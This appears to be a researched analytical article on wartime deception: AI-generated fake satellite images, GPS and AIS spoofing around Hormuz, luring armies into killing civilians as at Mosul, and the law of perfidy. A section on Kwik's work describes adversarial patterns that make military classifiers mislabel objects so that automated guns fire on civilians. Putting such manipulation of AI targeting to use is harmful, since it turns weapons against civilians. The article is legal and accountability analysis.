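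An AFP report in Dawn describes another fake, an AI-generated satellite image purporting to show American or Israeli jets hitting one of the aircraft that Iran had reportedly painted on the ground as decoys. Gibberish coordinates in the image revealed that it was fake. Such a fabrication could make an enemy doubt its own successful strikes, even if no one had painted a decoy.

The shortage of real pictures made checking harder. Satellite companies limited access to recent images of the region to prevent their use in targeting, and Planet Labs delayed the release of its high-resolution pictures by two weeks, according to Hvylya, which cites The Economist. Impostors also posed as trusted sources. One account on X used the logo of MizarVision, a real Chinese satellite-intelligence company that doesn't post there, to share pictures of burning oil facilities in Qatar. The smoke plumes were all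 at nearly the same stage because someone had copied one repeatedly.

Fake satellite pictures briefly became even easier to make in July, when Google added an AI image generator to Google Earth. *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that Google soon paused it. A picture labelled with its satellite and the time can be checked without analysing its pixels. Public orbital data will show whether that satellite was overhead, as an industry representative points out in ISS Tracker's *Do AI tools undermine trust in geospatial imagery?*. But a careful forger can consult the same data and pick a plausible time.

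### False ship positions

Large ships broadcast their identity and position by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), and websites publish the results. AIS takes the position from the ship's GPS receiver, so someone who feeds the receiver false signals can make a ship broadcast a false position without the crew's intent. This misleads everyone who follows the ship. Todd Humphreys, the aerospace expert who commented on the striped trucks, says in Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can’t trust their navigation screens* that an experienced crew will notice when the screen puts the ship on land, but crews on other ships see only the false broadcast.

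Windward's *GPS Jamming Disrupts 1,100 Ships in the Middle East Gulf* reports that interference affected more than 1,100 vessels in the Gulf region within 24 hours at the start of the war on Iran. Some vessels appeared to be at airports and a nuclear power plant, positions that anyone could recognize as false. Ten days later, ships off the United Arab Emirates falsely appeared to be sailing in straight lines toward the Strait of Hormuz, according to *Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026). That pattern looks odd for a group of ships, but a single ship on a straight course would look ordinary to both software and people.

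Deliberate falsification is common too. *Stats Snacks*, from the international marine insurers' association IUMI, reports that false voyages made up about 45% of reported tanker calls in the Gulf before the war and 57% after it began. These figures include only detected falsifications, so they don't show how often a false track gets past software or an analyst.

Radar satellites provide a separate check because they can detect a steel hull whether or not the ship is broadcasting. On April 15, they detected 19 vessels longer than 250 meters in the Hormuz area, which Windward uses as an example of the gap between ships' broadcasts and their real positions. Radar works well for exposing ghost ships and finding silent ones, but much less well for checking identity, since it can confirm that a tanker is there but not who owns it. Chatham House's *Conflict in the Strait of Hormuz is spilling into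 the Indian Ocean* (2026) describes how some other ships began using their transponders to identify as Chinese after Iran said it would let Chinese ships through. Fortune (2026) reports that ships replaced their destination with messages such as "China Owner and All Crew".

Those messages were meant to directly influence Iran's decisions about whom to attack. The reports don't establish whether Iran spared any ship because of a false message.

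### From misleading the public to changing a target

Most of these fabrications are known to have reached a large audience, including the Tehran Times picture and fake videos of Ukrainian soldiers surrendering near Pokrovsk. Euromaidan Press' *Russia floods social media with AI-generated fake videos of “surrendering” Ukrainian soldiers* reports that millions of people watched the videos. However, view counts don't show what a targeting team believed.

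The published evidence doesn't show that any of the fabricated pictures, videos or ship tracks from Iran and Ukraine described here changed a decision about what to strike. The false Russian reports come closest, because the Financial Times' source says they led to real orders, but those orders were about where troops should advance. Public sources don't allow a reliable count of the strike decisions that fabrications have changed across all wars. Armies rarely publish the evidence behind a strike, and a successful fabrication that nobody noticed would still be listed in the target file as good intelligence.

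### Checking against classified sensors

Intelligence agencies can counter much of this by pointing their own satellite or drone at the silo, or by listening for the crew's radio, instead of judging a photograph by its pixels. A company's two-week delay doesn't affect a government's own satellites. A fabricated launcher that exists only on Telegram should fail this check, and a fabrication of a large fixed object such as an air base nearly always will.

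The test is weaker for a small object that can hide or move. Suppose the satellite detects a launcher under trees only 40% of the time, like the sensor in the earlier example, and finds nothing at the silo. A reviewer who correctly counted the three copies as one report should lower the probability that a launcher is there from 17% to 11%. A reviewer who counted them as three independent reports would lower it only from 76% to 66%, and might still approve the strike. If the satellite arrives six hours after the post, a clear picture of an empty yard may only suggest that the launcher has left.

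A deceiver can also place a physical decoy for the sensor to find. If the photograph shows an inflatable launcher that is really standing beside the silo, the photograph is authentic, the geolocation is correct, and the satellite will confirm that the object is there. The post then leads the enemy to look there and expect a launcher, just as false radio traffic leads them to look for a dummy command post.

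Classified information isn't always better evidence than open-source information. Russia's generals had their own drones and satellites, but false reports of captures still reached Putin. At Minab, the school's public website was more accurate than the American military's database.

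## Luring a force into striking civilians

An army usually sets up a dummy launcher to make the enemy waste a missile. If the dummy stands beside an occupied apartment building, the missile may also kill the people who live there. A deceiver might want this because, once the enemy has killed civilians, local people may turn against it, its voters may want the campaign to end, and its commanders may restrict later strikes.

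Accusations of war crimes can add to the pressure. Lawfare is the use of law, or of accusations of illegality, to gain a military or political advantage, and an accusation used this way can still be true. The United States, for example, faced war-crimes accusations over the strike on the Minab school, although no one has established that Iran lured it into the strike.

### Four ways to put civilians in danger

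One method is to make a civilian site look military. A realistic dummy on a roof can fool both the classifier and the human reviewer, as can a real gunman who fires from a family's window and then leaves. A pattern that only software mistakes for a weapon would not fool the reviewer.

A deceiver can also hide the signs that civilians are present. The classifier and the reviewer may both correctly identify a genuine target, such as two snipers in an upstairs room, but be wrong about who else is in the building. If a family came in through a hole in the cellar wall, neither the software nor a person watching the drone video will count them.

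When an enemy hides civilians, seeing nobody is only weak evidence that a building is empty of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in ten houses used by snipers also holds 100 hidden civilians, and that observers would notice them only 20% of the time. If the observers see no civilians, the chance that the house holds them falls only from 10% to about 8%. Striking houses where observers saw no civilians would therefore endanger about eight civilians per strike on average, though the commander may estimate zero.

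A defender uses human shields by keeping civilians near a military target so that the attacker will hold fire. This works only if the attacker knows the civilians are there. It depends on a person's unwillingness to kill them, or on a rule in the weapon's software that has the same effect, and doesn't require a false belief or a classifier error.

A false tip, such as a report that a commander is meeting aides in a certain house, mainly deceives people. An officer has to trust the informant, and a reviewer has to accept the report. Software may combine the tip with other cues and nominate the house, but no image classifier needs to make a mistake. *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (Kwik, 2024) gives an example from the Second World War, when false British intelligence reports led Germany to bomb civilian neighborhoods by mistake. This differs from the lure described here because Britain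 presumably wanted to draw the bombs away from military targets, not to get its own people killed.

### The accusations in Mosul

Most of the public evidence about luring comes from the battle for Mosul, in northern Iraq, where a US-led coalition supported Iraqi troops against Islamic State (ISIS). On March 30, 2017, the coalition's spokesman, Colonel Joseph Scrocca, accused ISIS of "smuggling civilians into buildings so we won't see them" to bait the coalition into attacking. He said ISIS wanted to exploit the outcry and deter later strikes. *ISIS Hostage-Taking Caught on Video; Mosul Deaths Go To Formal Investigation* (Cronk, 2017) reports that Scrocca cited video from the previous day, which reportedly showed armed fighters forcing civilians into a building, killing one who resisted, and then fighting from the building.

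Officials spoke of at least three recent attempts, according to Military Times' *The Pentagon says this video shows ISIS using sinister new tactics* (2017). If the video shows what Scrocca described, it is good evidence that ISIS put civilians in a fighting position. It is weaker evidence of luring, because fighters might do the same thing to discourage an attack, in which case they would want the coalition to know the civilians were there.

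Another lure failed, according to an American colonel named Browning. He told Reuters that militants fired from the windows of a house and planned to slip next door through a hole in the wall, hoping that coalition jets would bomb the house. "We automatically knew what they were trying to do," Browning said in the version published by Asharq Al-Awsat. Software that marked the house as a source of gunfire would have been right, but Browning's team did better because they asked why the militants were making themselves so easy to find.

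The deadliest disputed case is the March 17, 2017, strike in Mosul's al-Jadidah district. Isler (2017), in *Executive Summary of the Investigation of the Alleged Civilian Casualty Incident*, gives the American military's findings. Two ISIS snipers were firing on Iraqi troops from the second story of a house, and a coalition aircraft dropped one 500-pound bomb on the snipers. The house collapsed, and the blast killed 101 civilians inside and four next door. Another 36 people may have been there.

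Investigators concluded that the bomb alone should have damaged no more than a fifth of the building. They found explosive residue that did not match the bomb and a crater some distance from where it had hit, and inferred that ISIS had stored more than four times as much explosive in the house as the bomb carried. Iraqi troops had watched the area for three days without seeing the civilians, and ISIS had knocked holes between houses to move unseen. Bad weather had also hampered drone surveillance for two days, according to Tomlinson (2017), in *ISIS Tricked US Into Bombing Building Where 100 Innocents Held Captive*.

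Tomlinson's article describes the Pentagon's briefing as finding that ISIS put the civilians in the basement and used the snipers as bait. The written summary doesn't go that far. It says that ISIS had driven families from their homes, and that they voluntarily sheltered in the house after a well-known neighbor invited them. It adds that ISIS fighters knew the families were there and warned the man next door to take his family away by that morning. If the summary is right, ISIS knowingly fought from a house full of civilians and explosives, but that doesn't establish that the snipers wanted the coalition to bomb it.

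Survivors dispute even this version. Ali Zanoun, one of the building's two survivors, told the Associated Press (AP) that armed men had never been in the house, according to CFJC Today's *Witnesses* (2017). After the Pentagon published its findings, another resident told the AP, in a report carried by Rudaw, that the house had contained no explosives, "only families". But in Hennessy-Fiske and Hennigan's *“Daesh” Traps People in Homes and Uses Snipers to Draw Airstrikes*, a woman from the same district describes ISIS fighters coming through holes in her walls and forcing her family into one room at gunpoint. She saw a sniper on a nearby roof shortly before an explosion leveled the block.

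People sheltering on the lower floors could have missed two snipers upstairs, and witnesses' memories can't disprove the physical evidence of the chemical traces. But the coalition was investigating its own strike, and its explosives experts gathered those traces. The evidence makes it plausible that explosives were stored there, but doesn't prove that anyone deliberately lured the coalition into striking civilians. No published account of the strike mentions a classifier, so the case only helps show how such a deception might fool people.

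### Why luring is usually not perfidy

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, permits most military deception. Article 37 lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as lawful ruses, as long as they break no other rule of the law of war.

The same article forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. Perfidy means leading enemies to believe that the law of war protects them, or obliges them to protect someone else, with intent to betray that trust. A soldier commits perfidy by pretending to surrender and then shooting the captors, who held their fire because they believed the law required it.

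A lure normally falls outside this definition for two reasons. First, a commander who bombs a house that seems to contain only snipers believes that the law does not protect the people inside, whereas perfidy exploits a belief that the law does protect someone. Second, the people who die are civilians, not the commander's troops. The lure could become perfidy if, for example, fighters posed as wounded civilians in the ruins and killed the soldiers who came to help.

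The definition of perfidy is deliberately narrow. According to Onishi (2023), *Toward Clarifying the Gap Between Prohibited Perfidy and Ruses*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) first proposed banning betrayals of confidence more generally, but several governments found this too vague and insisted on a link to legal protection. Onishi does not examine deceptions that harm civilians, because other rules may apply to them.

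Those other rules also keep most lures from being lawful ruses. Article 51(7) bans using civilians to make a place immune from attack and moving them to shield military targets. Article 58 requires each side, as far as feasible, to move civilians under its control away from military targets and to avoid putting such targets in densely populated areas. If ISIS warned one neighbor and then fought from a house it knew was full of families, it did the opposite of what Article 58 requires.

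| Method | What the attacker believes | Main rules against the deceiver |
|---|---|---|
| Making a home look military | The home is a lawful target | Article 58; Article 51(2), which bans attacks on civilians, if the deception itself counts as an attack |
| Hiding civilians near a real target | Few or no civilians are in danger | Article 58; arguably 51(7) |
| Using people as shields | Civilians are in danger, which is true | Article 51(7) |
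| Supplying a false tip | The home is a lawful target | The general duty to spare civilians in Article 57(1); perhaps 51(2) |

It is debatable whether Article 51(7) covers hidden civilians. They can't deter a strike if the attacker doesn't know about them, but the article also forbids using civilians to "favour or impede military operations", and a public outcry that stops later strikes could count as impeding those operations.

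Protocol I does not bind many of the forces discussed here. Some 175 states had ratified it by June 2025, but the United States, Iran and Israel had not, according to *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. It also mainly covers wars between states, and the campaign against ISIS was not one. Customary law fills much of the gap. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law cites an ICRC study finding that perfidy is banned in every kind of armed conflict. CCDCOE's *Perfidy and ruses of war* notes that the US military's manual defines the ban more narrowly, covering killing and wounding but not capture.

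Shielding is much better documented than luring. HR Voices' *Rule 97. Human Shields*, a copy of the ICRC's text on the customary ban, lists condemnations by states and the United Nations over conflicts in Liberia, Rwanda, Sierra Leone, Somalia, Tajikistan and the former Yugoslavia. A condemnation doesn't prove every allegation behind it. Shielding is also easier to establish than luring, because the defender wants the enemy to see the civilians, while someone luring an attack hides them and tries to leave no evidence.

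### When the deceiver manipulates the machine

Kwik studies a form of luring in which the deceiver fools the enemy's software. Kwik's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (Lieber Institute, 2024) opens with an invented example. Automated sentry guns in an occupied town shoot dozens of people coming home from market, all of them carrying toy turtles that a vendor had given away. The occupier's enemy had put a pattern on the turtles that made the guns' software classify them as rifles. After an outcry, the occupier withdraws all its sentry guns, including those that had never made a mistake.

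The turtles are modeled on a real one that a classifier labeled a rifle, but the massacre is fictional. The scenario also depends on guns that fire without human approval. To fool a human reviewer as well, the vendor would have had to hand out something like realistic toy guns.

Legally, each side could claim the other was the attacker, because the occupier owned the guns but its enemy caused them to fire on the shoppers. Kwik's answer depends mainly on what the deceiver knew and intended. Someone who wants the machine to kill civilians is attacking them through the enemy's weapon, which Article 51(2) prohibits. A deceiver who only wants the machine to waste ammunition, and doesn't care what it hits, is still carrying out an attack if they could reasonably foresee the harm. Making soldiers invisible to the software usually does not count as an attack, because it makes violence less likely.

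Kwik's position goes further than the Oslo Manual of 2020, in which a group of experts set out rules for interfering with enemy weapons. Kwik reads the manual as shifting responsibility to a person who manipulates a weapon intending to cause indiscriminate strikes, but not to one who only foresees them. Kwik argues that responsibility should shift in both cases, because the weapon's owner cannot detect many manipulations until the weapon fires. Otherwise, nobody who knew of the danger would have a duty to weigh the likely civilian deaths against the military gain.

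William Boothby, a retired British air commodore and military lawyer, sees a strong argument in the Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (2026) that someone who takes complete control of a weapon and uses it against its owner becomes the attacker. He thinks someone who only knocks a missile off course probably does not, and that the state that fired it remains responsible for the attack. He expects the cases in between to be hard to classify. A pattern that makes a gun target the wrong people is one of these cases, because the deceiver never steers the gun but largely decides whom it shoots.

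With a system such as Maven, a person makes the final decision, so Kwik suggests also asking whether it was reasonable for that person to follow the corrupted advice, and how far the deceiver could have foreseen that they would. The reviewer's role may also affect whether a trick counts as perfidy. If a pattern makes software label soldiers as Red Cross staff, Kwik doubts that anyone has been deceived in the legal sense, because a machine only executes its program. The argument for perfidy is stronger if a human operator cancels a strike because of the false label.

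There is no confirmed public case of anyone manipulating a classifier so that a military system attacked civilians. Kwik argues from laboratory results and hypothetical battles. Arif (2025), writing for the Australian military site The Forge, lists misdirected strikes among the dangers of such manipulation but cites no instance. It may still have happened, because a military might keep an incident secret or mistake it for an ordinary software error. Without public cases, nobody can estimate how likely it is.

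### Who is responsible when the attacker was fooled

After the al-Jadidah strike, American generals publicly disagreed about who was responsible for civilian deaths. Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, who led the coalition, said ISIS bore all the moral responsibility for civilian deaths in Iraq and Syria. A day later, his superior, General Joseph Votel, told Congress that American forces had a responsibility to meet a higher standard, and that ISIS bore responsibility "as well". Just Security's *ISIS Tactic of “Baiting” US-Coalition to Kill Civilians* supports Votel's position.

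Under Article 51(8) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, one side's violations do not release the other from its duties to civilians. The attacker must still do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that limit harm to civilians, and refrain from a strike if the expected civilian harm would be excessive (Article 57). If there is doubt about whether a house or school is serving a military purpose, Article 52 requires the attacker to presume that it isn't. A deceiver's responsibility for using civilians therefore does not reduce the attacker's responsibility for failing to verify the target.

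An attacker who is fooled after making every feasible check is in a different legal position from one who skipped checks. Suppose two commanders receive the same false tip about a house. One has a drone overhead and no urgent reason to strike, but orders the attack after a minute. The other has troops under fire from the house, no drone, and observers who have seen no civilians there in three days. The first commander has probably broken Article 57, but the second may not have, even if the second strike kills more people.

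The American inquiry put the al-Jadidah strike in the second category. Isler concluded that the officer who approved it did not know about the civilians or explosives and could not have predicted the result. That conclusion is weakened by a detail in the same summary: the coalition had watched ISIS expel families from their homes in the district, which was a reason to ask where they had gone. Just Security acknowledges that critics could argue planners should have allowed for the use of civilians as bait, since the Pentagon had already accused ISIS of it in the Syrian town of Manbij in 2016. It presumes that planners did, and adds that variations of the tactic are very hard to counter.

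A force that knows about a tactic is held to a higher standard only for checks that could detect it. Kwik likewise limits a weapon owner's duty to manipulations the owner could foresee and identify, though the owner must always keep monitoring the system.

### Do civilian deaths reduce support?

Luring a force into striking civilians is worthwhile only if the deaths hurt the side that causes them. Kwik relies on the legal scholar Michael Schmitt, who wrote that weaker sides often take the fight beyond the battlefield to break alliances or erode support for the enemy's war. Schmitt was describing motives, but political scientists have measured some of the effects.

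Lyall, Blair and Imai (2013), in *Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime*, surveyed about 2,750 men in mostly Pashtun areas of Afghanistan. Because asking openly about support for the Taliban would have been dangerous and unreliable, they described policies, told some respondents that the Taliban or the NATO-led force backed those policies, and compared how much people approved. Men harmed by the NATO-led force supported it less and the Taliban more. Harm by the Taliban did not raise support for the NATO-led force by a similar amount.

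*Who Takes the Blame?* (Condra and Shapiro, 2012) found that insurgent attacks in Iraq rose after coalition forces killed civilians and fell after insurgents killed them. One explanation is that residents gave more information to the side that had not harmed their neighbors.

The two results suggest that a lure would be riskier for insurgents in Iraq than in Afghanistan. In Iraq, it could backfire if people who learned of it blamed the insurgents for the deaths. In Afghanistan, exposing it might have helped NATO very little. This is a guess about how people would assign blame, because neither study separated lured strikes from others.

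Civilian deaths can also reduce support for a military campaign among the attacker's own public. In *Civilian Casualties and Public Support for Military Action*, Johns and Davies (2019) gave Americans and Britons descriptions of military operations with different numbers of civilian deaths. Support was consistently lower when the death toll was higher, though the effect was moderate. A single lured strike might therefore make a campaign less popular without ending it.

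### Scruples and excuses

Armies that try to spare civilians are more vulnerable to this kind of deception, because an enemy has more reason to expect them to show restraint after an outcry. Scrocca made this argument in 2017, saying that ISIS knew how far the coalition went to protect civilians. Stars and Stripes' *US-led coalition adjusts tactics to counter Islamic State* reports that the coalition then changed its tactics because of the suspected lures. If such a change means fewer strikes, the enemy has achieved one of its aims and has a reason to try again.

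Abandoning the restrictions would kill more civilians and, if the survey results are a guide, reduce support for the army. It is better to make lures less likely to work. Browning's team did this by recognizing that the gunfire was a lure. A force can also watch a house for longer, use a smaller weapon, or send troops around it, though each can put soldiers at greater risk.

Attackers can also claim they were tricked to excuse careless strikes. Human Rights Watch (2017) documented seven apparent coalition or Iraqi attacks in west Mosul between February and April 2017 that killed at least 44 civilians, and concluded that the attackers' precautions seemed inadequate. Satellite images of one neighborhood showed more than 380 impact sites consistent with large air-dropped bombs. Amnesty International reported that coalition strikes in east Mosul in January 2017 destroyed three houses and killed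 five members of one family and a neighbor. Survivors said that ISIS fighters were in a room of the house and were unharmed. The fighters' presence might explain why the coalition chose the target, but it does not show whether the coalition had checked whether the family was there.

Scrocca publicly accused ISIS of baiting strikes on the day he announced the formal investigation into al-Jadidah, eight weeks before the military published its findings. The video the Pentagon released that April showed a different building, 12 days after the strike in al-Jadidah. The accusation may have been sincere, and it may have been correct about other buildings, but an army that says the enemy lured it into a particular strike should be able to show what its staff saw beforehand and how they checked for civilians.
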